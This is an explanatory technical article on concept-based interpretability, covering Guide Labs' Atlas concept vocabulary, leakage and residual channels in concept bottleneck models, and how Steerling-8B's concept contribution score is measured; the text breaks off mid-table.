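Guide Labs, a company that trains language models to work through named concepts, needed a vocabulary for nearly everything people write about. The company's *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Atlas, the pipeline that built this vocabulary. The team cut 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and computer code, into 44 million short passages. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, then gave each passage 10 to 15 free-form tags for its topic, purpose, tone and minor details. A passage about catching rare Pokémon got tags such as "shiny-mechanics" and "how-to".

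A second model turned each tag into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm grouped tags with similar numbers. Mistral then scored samples from the centre, the edge and the whole of each cluster for coherence. For each cluster that passed, Mistral wrote a name of one to six words and a one-sentence description. The team then merged concepts with similar names and descriptions, lowering the required similarity from 0.95 to 0.85 over three rounds.

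| Step | What remains | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Tag the passages | About 500 million tags, 14 million of them different | Anything Mistral didn't mention |
| Cluster the tags | 80,000 clusters | Differences between tags in a cluster |
| Check coherence | 62,557 clusters | 17,443 clusters of loosely related tags |
| Merge | About 33,600 concepts | Differences between neighbouring concepts |

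*Atlas*, an earlier account of the pipeline (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025), gives the number of rejected clusters. In Guide Labs' illustration of a rejected cluster, the tags are "karrablast", "karol", "kadare" and "kalendar", which have little in common except their spelling. Rejecting this cluster is reasonable, but it also discards the tags for Karrablast, a Pokémon, and Kadare, a novelist. In the illustration of merging, a concept for the foundations of machine learning and another for its applications become "Machine Learning Methods & Applications". After that merge, nobody can use this vocabulary to ask whether a model treats the two differently.

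Rare ideas can also be lost, though less obviously. Most tags occur fewer than five times, according to Monson and colleagues, and the pipeline clusters these tags rather than discarding them. But Mistral names each cluster from a sample of 50 to 100 of its tags, and the sampling favours frequent ones, so a rare idea usually ends up under the name of a more common one in the same cluster. Later, when a smaller model applies the concepts to the full training text, a cap on the number of concepts per passage can remove minor ones.

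Guide Labs made an editorial choice when it balanced its sample across its categories of documents, but it presents the mix of subjects, with science at 38% of concepts, as a reflection of the training text. The team also wrote some labels in advance instead of mining them: about 80 for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups, and 8 for matters relevant to AI alignment. An auditor looking for deception or manipulation would depend heavily on the eight alignment labels.

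Atlas does not provide a single natural set of concepts. *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) used an improved version of the pipeline on a different collection of web text and produced 16,790 concepts, about half as many as the earlier version. The most common label, "matter-of-fact", applies to 84% of the passages, so knowing that a passage has this label rules out very little.

### Do people recognise the Atlas concepts?

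Mistral wrote the tags, scored the clusters, named them and then rated how well the names fitted the text. It rated 98% of the concept assignments in its sample at 2 or higher on a five-point scale, but its instructions define a 2 as a weak or tangential connection. People who rated a small sample gave somewhat higher scores. These ratings would not reveal a name that a language model rates highly but that means little to a person, so Guide Labs ran a separate study with human annotators.

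For each of 100 concepts, the team listed the words with the highest lift, which is a word's frequency in passages with the concept divided by its frequency in all passages. A word that appears in 2% of passages about sailing and 0.1% of all passages has a lift of 20. Nine annotators saw only these words, wrote their own name for each list and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They gave a clear yes in 55% of cases, a borderline rating in 27% and a no in 17%.

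Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names by other annotators and 2.72 or lower for names of similar but wrong concepts. Atlas did well, given that the human names had the advantage of being based on the same words the raters saw. This supports the naming step, at least for these 34 concepts, which are about one in a thousand of the total. The raters could not identify what the vocabulary lacked because they saw only concepts that had passed every filter.

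Guide Labs trained a language model on the Atlas labels but also let it learn further features of its own, which give some idea of what the labels miss. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) reports some that people could name afterwards, including British spelling, typing errors, broken characters, numbers written as words, and "you" in six languages. A person would recognise any of these at once, but someone summarising a passage about tax law would be unlikely to tag it "British spelling".

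### Names that come after the discovery

In methods such as ACE and sparse autoencoders, an algorithm finds the concepts first, and a person or a language model names them afterward. In principle, these methods can find concepts nobody had thought of, such as a hospital tag or a typing error, although the algorithm's settings can still exclude some, as HU-MCD's minimum region size does.

Naming features brings people's expectations back in. A common method is to look at the handful of images or words that activate a feature most and say what they share. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about how much selection this can involve. To illustrate what three parts of a network respond to, they extracted eight image patches for each part and picked three for each that seemed to share one meaning. They warn that this may make the network look tidier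 than it is.

### What is easy to name

People and language models both tend to list common concepts. Shi and colleagues gave one model a fixed, general-purpose list of 15,000 concepts and compared it with ordinary CLIP, which has no such list. The model with the list correctly classified 95.3% of images from the ten everyday classes of CIFAR-10, against 96.2% for CLIP. On the 200 bird species, it classified 36.3% correctly, against 62.3% for CLIP. They suggest that the list may lack the details that separate similar birds.

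Annotators can also label only the concepts they can see. In the robot pictures of Skirzyński and colleagues, lowering the resolution can hide a robot's mouth from people while a model still detects its shape. No annotator could label that shape from the picture, however useful it was to the model. The 30-character limit and Atlas's six-word names both favour ideas that already have a short expression, so a property that takes a paragraph to explain gets split up, simplified or dropped.

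People who build concept vocabularies often want annotators to agree, since a concept that nobody can label consistently is hard to use. Agreement is modest even for concepts that passed several filters. The Atlas annotators agreed unanimously on whether a word list formed a recognisable concept for only 53% of the lists. Dropping disputed concepts would make the labels more reliable, but it would also remove distinctions that only experts can make. For example, an ornithologist may tell red from rufous every time, and so may a network trained on thousands of birds, but the average crowd worker cannot.

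Most of these lists are also in English. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue, so a Russian annotator might list two colours where an English one lists "blue". An encyclopedia offers a wider choice of concepts. Roberto Navigli and his co-authors (2025) describe Concept-pedia, which uses Wikipedia to label images with more than 165,000 concepts. But a texture with no name in any language is unlikely to have a Wikipedia article.

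The hardest bias to notice is the one towards what the researcher already expects. Someone who believes that a network reads bone age from the bones will test concepts about bones, and a good score will seem to confirm the belief. Skirzyński and colleagues show how easily an ordinary accuracy check can miss such a mistake. In one version of their task, having knees counts against a robot being of a certain type. They required the weight for knees to be zero or positive, as a practitioner might, and the fitted model set it to zero, so the concept stayed on the list but had no effect. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, a drop that few people would investigate.

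### Neurons that respond to something missing

All these methods mostly look for concepts that are present. Hesse and colleagues show that networks also widely use the absence of concepts. They define a neuron as encoding a concept's absence if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation.

Suppose a neuron computes 2 × "red fur" − 3 × "spaniel snout", and the network replaces negative results with zero. An Irish setter has red fur and no spaniel snout, so the neuron's activation is 2. A Sussex spaniel has both, so the result is −1 and the activation is 0. Someone who looks at the images with the highest activations will see setters but no spaniel snouts, so they will name the neuron "red fur" and miss that a spaniel snout suppresses it. That name wrongly predicts that the neuron will activate for the Sussex spaniel, and it leaves out how the neuron helps tell the two breeds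 apart.

To find such concepts, Hesse and colleagues looked for the image patches that lower a neuron's activation most, measured before negative values are set to zero. They then took the 100 images that activate each neuron most strongly and pasted a patch into a corner of each. In VGG19, the average activation fell from 2.98 to 2.68 with a random patch and to 0.94 with a suppressing one. In the last layer before the classifier, suppressing patches had a statistically significant effect beyond that of random patches on all 512 units in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 in the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

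These counts show that suppression is nearly universal, which is partly expected because the researchers chose the patches for their low activations. They don't show that each neuron has one suppressing concept that a person could name. Suppressing patches changed 84% of ResNet-50's correct answers, against 8% for random patches, but a patch showing another animal also gives the network positive evidence for that animal. When the researchers allowed patches only to lower activations, the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%.

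A concept vocabulary can express an absence if the concept is on the list and the surrogate allows negative weights. In ELUDE, for example, a floor counted against "outdoors". But a language model asked how to recognise an Irish setter is unlikely to mention a spaniel's snout. Labels for absence are also poor. Atlas records only which concepts a passage has, and never confirms that one is missing. Shi and colleagues run their detector only on the concepts listed for the image's own class and treat all others as absent. When people checked a sample of these supposedly absent concepts that the trained model had given high values, 72.9% were present.

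A network can still rely on the absence of a feature after researchers have corrected its reliance on the feature's presence. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant one did. A standard remedy, which penalises the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign, raised accuracy on photographs without patches from 51% to 77%. But the network had also learned to treat a missing patch as evidence of cancer, and the remedy did not address that. When the researchers put patches beside malignant lesions instead, the network recognised only 17% of them.

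Also penalising the network for using the absence of a patch raised that figure to 43%. Accuracy on photographs without patches reached 81%, the same as for a network trained without the fault, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that they had removed the bias. But the network still classified more than half of the malignant lesions as benign when a patch lay beside them.

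## What happens when a model must answer through an incomplete set of concepts?

A concept bottleneck model has to compute its answers from a set of concepts, so missing concepts affect the answers themselves. When concepts are missing from a post-hoc explanation, the explanation is incomplete, but the network being explained works as well as before.

### The sufficiency assumption

The design assumes that once someone knows the true concepts, the input says nothing more about the answer. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, note that bottleneck models make this assumption implicitly and that real problems often violate it. In the notation of information theory, it is

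I(*Y*; *X* | *C*) ≈ 0

Here *X* is the input, *C* the true concept values and *Y* the correct answer. The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the input reduces uncertainty about *Y* for someone who already knows *C*. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Suppose that 100 photographs show three species that differ only in their wings and beaks:

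| Species | Yellow wings | Hooked beak | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 25 |
| B | Yes | No | 25 |
| C | No | No | 50 |

If the vocabulary includes both concepts, they determine the species, and the conditional mutual information is zero. If it includes only "yellow wings", half of the photographs are certainly species C, and the other half are equally likely to be A or B. The uncertainty is zero for the first half and one bit for the second, which averages to half a bit. The photograph removes this uncertainty because it shows the beak, so the conditional mutual information is half a bit, and the assumption fails by that amount.

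A model that passes on only "yes" or "no" for the wings can classify at most 75 of the 100 photographs correctly. To do better, it has to pass on information about the beak in some other way.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy a "hard" bottleneck model, which turns every concept into a yes or no, loses when it has fewer concepts. On the 200 bird species, accuracy fell from 69.6% with 112 concepts to 47.9% with 22. On 50 kinds of animal, it fell from 92.3% with 85 concepts to 68.2% with nine.

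Missing information was the main problem only for the animals. A linear classifier given the true values of the nine attributes reached 76.2% accuracy, while an ordinary network without concepts reached 92.5%. For the birds, accuracy with the true values of the 22 attributes was 84.9%, so most of the hard model's errors came from attributes it had predicted wrongly. A larger vocabulary probably helps with the birds partly because, when the model predicts one attribute wrongly, overlapping attributes can compensate.

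### How "wing colour: 0.73" can encode a species

Most bottleneck models pass on a number between 0 and 1 for each concept, which can carry more information than a yes or no. How much more it carries depends on the training. Koh and colleagues compared three methods. Independent training fits the two parts of the model separately, and the second part learns from the true concept labels. Sequential training fits the first part and then trains the second on its predictions. Joint training fits both at once, minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts, where the researcher chooses the weight λ.

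Suppose that joint training on the three species uses only "yellow wings". The first part of the model sees the whole photograph, beak included, and could learn to produce these values:

| Species | Correct label for "yellow wings" | Model's value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.73 |
| B | 1 | 0.95 |
| C | 0 | 0.05 |

The second part learns that a value around 0.73 means A, a higher one B and a low one C. It gets every species right, and the concept values are also all correct when rounded at 0.5. The value 0.73 encodes a hooked beak, but a reader who sees "wing colour: 0.73" will assume that the model is fairly sure the wings are yellow. If an expert sees that the wings are yellow and raises the value to 1, the model changes its answer from A, which was correct, to B.

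This extra information is leakage, and the training objective rewards it. A common concept penalty for a true concept with value *v* is −ln *v*. Lowering the value for species A from 0.95 to 0.73 raises that penalty by 0.26 on a quarter of the photographs, an average of 0.066. Telling A from B removes a penalty of ln 2, or 0.69, on half of the photographs, an average of 0.35. Leakage therefore lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 5. If the model used 0.90 for species A instead of 0.73, that threshold would be about 25.

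*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that leakage fell as λ rose but never reached zero. When λ was above about 10, training could favor the concepts so heavily that the models learned the task poorly.

In the same paper's medical example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy using concepts such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model's value for tumour grade also encodes clues about spread, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to grade.

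*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a representation sufficient if it retains all the information about a concept and minimal if it contains only that information. Training on concept labels encourages sufficiency but does little to enforce minimality, which is partly why human labels matched only 29.4% of the answers of Koh and colleagues' bird model.

### The first tests for leakage

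In 2021, two groups showed that a model's concept values could predict answers better than the true concept values could. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used knee x-rays with ten medical concepts. They trained models with one concept at a time to predict the arthritis grade, and compared each model with a predictor given that concept's true value.

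The jointly trained model had a lower typical error than the predictor given the true value for all ten concepts, at 0.44 to 0.50 compared with 0.59 to 0.80. Its error with all ten concepts was 0.42, so a single concept value carried nearly as much information about the grade as the full set. Models trained independently or sequentially performed much more like the predictor given the true value, which suggested that separate training might solve the problem.

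Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that models trained sequentially could also leak information. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a model with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every image, so the true labels carried no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network predicted this from the model's concept values with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's value for "is a 4" depends on how much a digit resembles a 4, and a 9 and a 0, for example, differ in this.

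Another of their experiments used three yes-or-no concepts, and the answer was "yes" when at least two were true. A network given the true values of two concepts reached a ROC AUC of 0.875 out of a possible 1. A jointly trained bottleneck model with only those two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its two concept values also predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although the concepts were independent in the data.

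Rounding the concept values to yes or no removes most of the room for leakage, and Parisini and colleagues treat independently trained models with rounded values as leakage-free by definition. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture much of the structure of the data, as random directions do in post-hoc explanations.

### Measuring leakage in bits

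Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as the information that the predicted concept values *ĉ* give about the answer *y* beyond what the true concepts *c* already give:

leakage = H(*y* | *c*) − H(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

H is the remaining uncertainty. Estimating the two terms takes two classifiers, one trained on the true concepts and the other on the true and predicted concepts together. In the three-species example, the true wing colour leaves half a bit of uncertainty and the value 0.73 removes it, so the leakage is half a bit.

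In tests on artificial data with controlled amounts of leakage, the measure's estimates moved in the right direction in nearly all settings. Some were negative, though, which is impossible for a true amount of information. The measure is therefore better for comparing models than for giving an exact figure, at least when data are scarce.

Parisini and colleagues instead score each concept separately. Their concepts-task leakage score is

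[I(*ĉ*, *y*) − I(*c*, *y*)] ÷ H(*y*), or zero if this is negative.

I is the information that one quantity gives about the other. In the example, the species has 1.5 bits of uncertainty. The true wing colour supplies 1 bit and the model's value supplies all 1.5, so the difference is 0.5 bits and the score is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third. A second score, for interconcept leakage, measures whether the predicted concepts give more information about one another than the true concepts do.

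The two approaches can give different results. If the vocabulary is complete, the true concepts leave no uncertainty about the answer, so Makonnen and colleagues' measure must be zero. The wing value could still reveal the beak, which Parisini and colleagues' scores would detect. But those scores cover single concepts or pairs, so they could miss information that appears only when several values are combined, as in the XOR example.

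Ordinary accuracy can miss leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple three-dimensional shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When the researchers replaced the concept values with the exact true values, the first model performed as well as the true concepts allowed, while the second fell 67 percentage points short of that level. Across eight datasets, the correlation between this shortfall and the concepts-task score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

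The team also removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets and trained models at three values of λ. Leakage was higher with the incomplete set of concepts in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

### The case for leakage

Researchers have mostly treated leakage as a fault to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (June 2026) argues that models often need some leakage. He considers incomplete vocabularies normal, because labelling is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need. Vocabularies from language models don't remove the problem, since the models built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

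His first experiment varied the number of concepts used to train bird classifiers. Using fewer did the most damage to models that limit leakage, such as independently trained ones. He then compared two models with only 22 attributes. The independently trained model classified 47.6% of the photographs correctly, while a hybrid model with 500 additional unlabeled values classified 73.3% correctly. The two predicted the named attributes almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.939 and 0.937.

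Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra values hold the information about the answer that the named concepts lack, and the information about each named concept is in the value that a person would correct. To encourage this, he adds a penalty for wrong answers that the model gives when all the named concepts are set to their true values. With this penalty, several leaky models that had not responded to corrections began to improve when someone corrected their concepts.

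He also checked whether the hybrid model used the named concepts as the strict model did. For each species, he listed the five values with the largest weights in each model. On average, the two lists shared 4.3 values, compared with 4.5 for two strict models trained from different random starting points and 2.0 for a hybrid model without the penalty. This is good evidence that the penalty makes the named concepts matter. But we can infer little from it about the other 500 values, whose small weights can add up. Since the two models predict the attributes equally well, most of the 26-point gain in accuracy probably came through those values.

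The main objection to a leaky model is that a person who reads its concept values can no longer work out how it reached its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete vocabulary can fully explain its predictions. But an incomplete vocabulary can fully explain the model's answer, even though it cannot fully explain the bird's species. If a strict model passes on only a yes or no for each concept, its answers, right or wrong, follow entirely from those values. Its output residual, measured from the concept values it displays, is therefore zero, while the hybrid model's is not.

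Parisini and colleagues conclude that if a vocabulary is incomplete and no more labels are available, the task does not suit a concept-based model. They are particularly critical of concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number. The accuracy of these models on the bird photographs hardly changed when researchers removed up to 90% of the attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga would count that as a practical strength, but it also means that accuracy is almost useless for judging whether the named concepts explain the answers.

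Critics also worry that leaked information will include misleading shortcuts, such as a hospital tag. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this concern and sets it aside because shortcuts affect all neural networks. But people may choose a concept model because they expect its listed concepts to expose such a shortcut.

### Does the model still use the named concepts?

The hybrid model's 500 extra values form a residual channel, an explicit path for information the named concepts miss. Guide Labs' language model Steerling-8B has one too. In principle, a separate channel keeps this information out of the concept values and lets researchers measure how much the model depends on the channel.

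Ordinary training doesn't force the residual channel to carry only the missing information, though. When Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled third value to their two-concept model, that value did not reliably learn the missing concept, and it sometimes contained information about the two named ones. If the channel already contains the wing colour, the model can use that and ignore the value labelled "yellow wings".

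Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* by changing values in trained models. They supplied the true concepts, then the concepts predicted for another image chosen at random, then a random residual. During training, the part of the model that computes the answer received the true concept labels, so training could not make the concept values leak information.

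One task was to classify CIFAR-100 photographs, using 20 broad groups of five classes each as the concepts. An ideal residual would record only which of the five classes in a group was correct. The table shows accuracy on this task and the bird task. The "separated" models had a penalty on mutual information between the concepts and the residual.

| Model | No change | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random residual |
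|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, no residual | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Birds, ordinary residual | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Birds, separated residual | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |
| CIFAR-100, no residual | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary residual | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100, separated residual | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |

With an ordinary residual, the bird model's accuracy fell only from 79% to 75% when it received another bird's attributes, even though the 112 attributes were enough to identify every species. Supplying the true attributes raised its accuracy to 93%, so a researcher who tested only correct values would have thought that the model relied on the attributes.

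Testing with wrong values is therefore important. In a third kind of bird model, the researchers removed linear correlations between the concepts and the residual. This model matched the separated model's 96% accuracy when given true attributes, but when given another bird's attributes, it still got 60% right, against 19% for the separated model. Removing linear correlations leaves more complicated relationships that the network can use.

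Separation can also reduce accuracy. When Zabounidis and colleagues used the noisy attribute labels for individual bird photographs, accuracy fell from 76% to 73% because the penalty made the model depend more on concepts that were often wrong.

### When a correct value makes the answer worse

Doctors and bird experts are unlikely to check every concept, so a model also has to work when they correct only some of them. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, shows that his two conditions for benign leakage don't guarantee that corrections help.

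The proof constructs cases in which one condition holds exactly and the other as closely as desired, yet a correction increases the error by any chosen amount. The conditions restrict what information the values contain, but not how the model responds to an unfamiliar combination of them. Suppose a model always mistakes yellow wings for brown in dim photographs, and its residual records the dim light. It never sees "yellow" together with "dim" during training, so if an expert then corrects the wing colour to "yellow", nothing the model has learned determines its answer.

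To see how common the problem is, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 vocabularies of 50 bird attributes and trained hybrid models on each. They corrected the attributes one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, the models did slightly better on average once all 50 were correct. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections.

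The team then added a penalty for any single correction that increases the error. The share of orders with a harmful stage fell to 51.4%, and the average size of the worst increase fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Both increases are small compared with the 0.0198 increase from correcting everything in models with neither penalty. Harmful stages were therefore common but did little damage on average, though the effect on individual photographs could still be large. Harm was greater for vocabularies that left out more information about the species.

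### Letting corrections reach the residual

The dim photograph causes a problem because the expert changes the concept but not the residual. In Marcou and colleagues' models, correcting a concept also updates the residual. These models extend the earlier stochastic concept bottleneck model, which learns how concepts vary together so that correcting one can adjust the others.

A Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Model predicts a score for each named concept and each residual value, with positive scores meaning "probably yes". It treats the scores as draws from a joint bell-shaped distribution and also predicts their covariances, which describe how they tend to move together for that particular image. For one corrected concept, the update is

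new residual score = old residual score + (covariance ÷ variance of the concept) × (corrected concept score − predicted concept score)

Suppose the model gave "yellow wings" a score of −1 and a person corrects it to 3. If the concept's variance is 2 and its covariance with a residual score is 1, the residual score rises by ½ × 4 = 2. A residual score of −0.5 becomes 1.5, which raises its probability of "yes" from about 38% to 82%. If the covariance is zero, the correction does not change the residual score. Using covariance in this way is nearly the opposite of the approach of Zabounidis and colleagues, who tried to make the concepts and the residual independent.

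Marcou and colleagues used 20 residual values and included Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty. The table shows accuracy on the incomplete vocabularies before any corrections.

| Model | Birds, 22 attributes | Animals, 9 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic bottleneck without a residual | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Stochastic bottleneck with a residual | 68.2% | 91.8% |
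| Ordinary network without concepts | 64.8% | 92.5% |

The residual recovered nearly all the accuracy lost on the animals and made the bird model slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. With all 22 bird attributes corrected, the new model's accuracy was above 90%. The true attributes alone allowed 84.9%, so the model combined them with information from its residual.

The penalty mattered most when the residual was large. With 500 residual values and no penalty, correcting the bird attributes barely changed accuracy. Adding the penalty made the model respond to corrections about as strongly as it did with 20 residual values.

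These results show that an accurate model with a residual can still respond to its named concepts, but not how much the new update contributes, because Marcou and colleagues did not compare their model with an otherwise identical one whose residual stays fixed during corrections. They also acknowledge that the learned covariances may be too weak to change the residual much. And they tested only true concept values, so they did not repeat the 2023 test that the ordinary bird model failed, when it kept 75% accuracy with another bird's attributes.

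## How much of a language model's output passes through named concepts?

The bird models with a residual channel choose among only 200 species. Steerling-8B, the language model that Guide Labs built around its Atlas concepts, chooses among about 100,000 words and word fragments, called tokens, at every position in a text. It has 33,732 named concepts, three times as many unnamed ones that it learned itself, and a residual for everything else. Guide Labs calculates that concepts account for 0.876 of an average prediction, but this figure counts named and unnamed concepts together.

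### Three parts of one score

Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, so it fills in a block of 64 blank positions over several steps instead of writing strictly from left to right. For each blank, its 32 layers produce 4,096 activations, called the final hidden state, *h*. An ordinary language model has a list of weights, *w*, for each token, and the token's score is the weighted sum of the model's final activations. Tokens with higher scores are more probable.

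Guide Labs placed a concept module between the hidden state and the scores. A small network reads *h* and gives each named concept a value between 0 and 1. Each concept also has an embedding, which is a concept vector that the model learns during training. Multiplying every value by its embedding and adding up the results gives the named part of the hidden state, *k*. A second network does the same for 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels, and produces the part *u*. The residual is whatever remains:

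*ε* = *h* − *k* − *u*

Because each score is a weighted sum, it splits in the same way:

score of a token = *w*·*k* + *w*·*u* + *w*·*ε*

As in MCD, the split is exact only because the remainder is one of its terms. It would be just as exact with shuffled concept names or random embeddings, so exactness is not evidence that the concepts mean anything.

The three parts also always add up to *h*, so deleting the concept module after training would not change the scores an unedited Steerling-8B produces. If the module labeled a passage about sailing as tax law, the residual would offset the error and the output would stay the same.

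The module influences the model mainly during training. Guide Labs randomly deleted some of the residual so that the model would learn to predict tokens without relying on it. For some predictions, the company also replaced the named part with one computed from the correct labels. These labels cover whole passages, so the training objective combines a concept's values on the separate tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

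1 − (1 − *k*₁)(1 − *k*₂)(1 − *k*₃)…

For example, values of 0.5 on three tokens give 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. Another objective trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what is left of *h* after subtracting the labelled ones, so the discovered part approximates whatever the labelled concepts don't capture.

### What the 0.876 includes

Guide Labs measures how much the model depends on its concepts with a score called concept contribution:

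(|named| + |discovered|) ÷ (|named| + |discovered| + |residual|)

Each term is that part's contribution to the score of the predicted token, and the bars denote absolute values. The average over held-out text was 0.876. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), which announced the model, gives the figure as "over 84%".

Suppose that the model has to complete "The jury found the defendant…" and the contributions are as follows:

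| Next word | Named | Discovered | Residual | Score | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| guilty | +4 | −3.5 | +0.5 | 1 | 0.94 |
| innocent | +4 | −3.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.94 |

The formula counts contributions in full even when they cancel each other out. For "guilty", it gives 7.5 ÷ 8, or 0.94, although the residual supplies half of the net score of 1.

The residual matters even more for the choice between the two words. Which word is more probable depends only on the difference between their scores, and the concepts change both scores by the same amount. The two words would be equally likely without the residual, but with it "guilty" is 2.7 times as likely as "innocent".

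These numbers are deliberately extreme, but something similar could easily happen. Guide Labs describes its concepts as mostly topics of passages, and you can't predict the verdict just from knowing that a passage is about a criminal trial.

The formula also counts named and discovered concepts together. Contributions of 0.25 from named concepts, 7.25 from discovered ones and 0.5 from the residual would again give 0.94, though named concepts would contribute 3% of the total. The paper's text and tables, including the appendices, give no separate number for named concepts.

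The discovered concepts can change the score even when the set of named concepts stays the same. In a smaller model with about 1.5 billion parameters, Guide Labs restricted the embeddings of the discovered concepts to 256 dimensions to save memory. Concept contribution fell from about 0.90 to 0.80, while the named concepts matched their labels as well as before.

Outsiders can measure the named share because Guide Labs has published a notebook that splits each token's score into the three parts. The most useful measurement would calculate how much each part contributes to the score differences between the most likely tokens.

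### Does the share grow with the model?

Guide Labs trained smaller concept models at four levels of computing power, the highest about 30 times the lowest. Concept contribution tended to rise with computing power, both in diffusion models and in models that generate text from left to right.

The company then fitted two curves to the small diffusion models and used them to predict the result for Steerling-8B, which took about 250 times as much computing power as the largest of those models. The curve based on computing power alone predicted 0.915, which was too high, and the one that treated model size and amount of training text separately predicted 0.844, which was too low.

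The curves differ more in the long run. The first levels off at 1, which would mean that the residual eventually stops contributing. The second levels off at 0.864, slightly below what Steerling-8B has already reached, though its margin of error extends to 0.882. We therefore can't tell from the small models whether the residual would disappear in a much larger one. Even if it did, the unnamed concepts might have replaced it.

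### Do the concepts match their names?

To test the names, Guide Labs looked at which tokens each named concept promotes most. The language model Mistral, which had also named the concepts, rated from 1 to 5 how well these tokens matched the name. The average rating was 3.77. Mistral's instructions defined 3 as many tokens being off topic and 4 as most tokens fitting, with minor noise.

This rating covers only the tokens a concept makes more likely. The tokens it makes less likely can be unrelated to its name. When Guide Labs subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing" from the scores, words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept normally lowers their scores. The company changed its method for suppressing concepts to leave the scores of such words unchanged. But concept contribution still counts the lowered score of "breakpoints" as part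 of what "publishing" contributes.

A model can also predict text well when its concepts match their names poorly. Guide Labs trained two smaller models and varied how often each received correct concept labels. When one model received them at least half of the time, its average rating rose to about 3.7. When Guide Labs phased them out for the other, its rating stalled near 2.6, but the two models predicted text equally well.

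The company also tested whether the module detects the right concepts. Its announcement reports an AUC of 96.2% on held-out text, where random guessing would give 50%. The paper reports an average detection error of 0.002, but this is low mainly because nearly every concept is absent from any given passage. The company's labelling model assigns about eight of the 33,732 concepts to a passage, so even giving every concept the same tiny probability would produce an error of 0.0022.

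### Overlap between named and discovered concepts

If the named and discovered concepts carry the same information, dividing the credit between them is partly arbitrary. For example, one group may add 4 points to a score while the other subtracts 3.5. Guide Labs therefore penalised linear correlation between the two groups during training.

The penalty worked for most of the first training stage, but overlap rose sharply in the final third. Guide Labs attributes the rise to two scheduled changes in training: by that point, the company was blanking out most of each text, and the model was relying more on its own concept values and less on the correct labels. The timing fits this explanation, but no experiment separated the two causes.

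A second stage, called mid-training, used another 150 billion tokens. Guide Labs deleted the residual more often, phased out the correct labels and penalised correlation between the residual and the named concepts. It also limited each prediction to 32 named and 128 discovered concepts. Finally, it trained the model to follow instructions.

| | First stage | After mid-training | After instruction training |
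|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match with names, out of 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Overlap (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |

Mid-training reduced the overlap by 19%, but instruction training raised it well above its earlier level. The version that answers users' questions therefore has both the highest concept contribution and the most overlap. Guide Labs suggests that answers may contain quite different concepts from the questions, which could make concepts harder to predict, but it hasn't tested this.

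Even a low overlap score would not prove that the groups are separate, because the measure detects only linear relationships. Networks can also use nonlinear ones, as the bird models with a residual showed.

### Steering the model with a concept

If a concept's embedding represents what its name suggests, adding it to the model's activations should make the model write about that concept. Guide Labs tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts, adding each embedding at several layers while the model wrote 128 tokens. Mistral rated how strongly the text expressed the concept and how good the text was, each from 0 to 2. Guide Labs combined the two ratings using the harmonic mean, which is low if either rating is low.

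| | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
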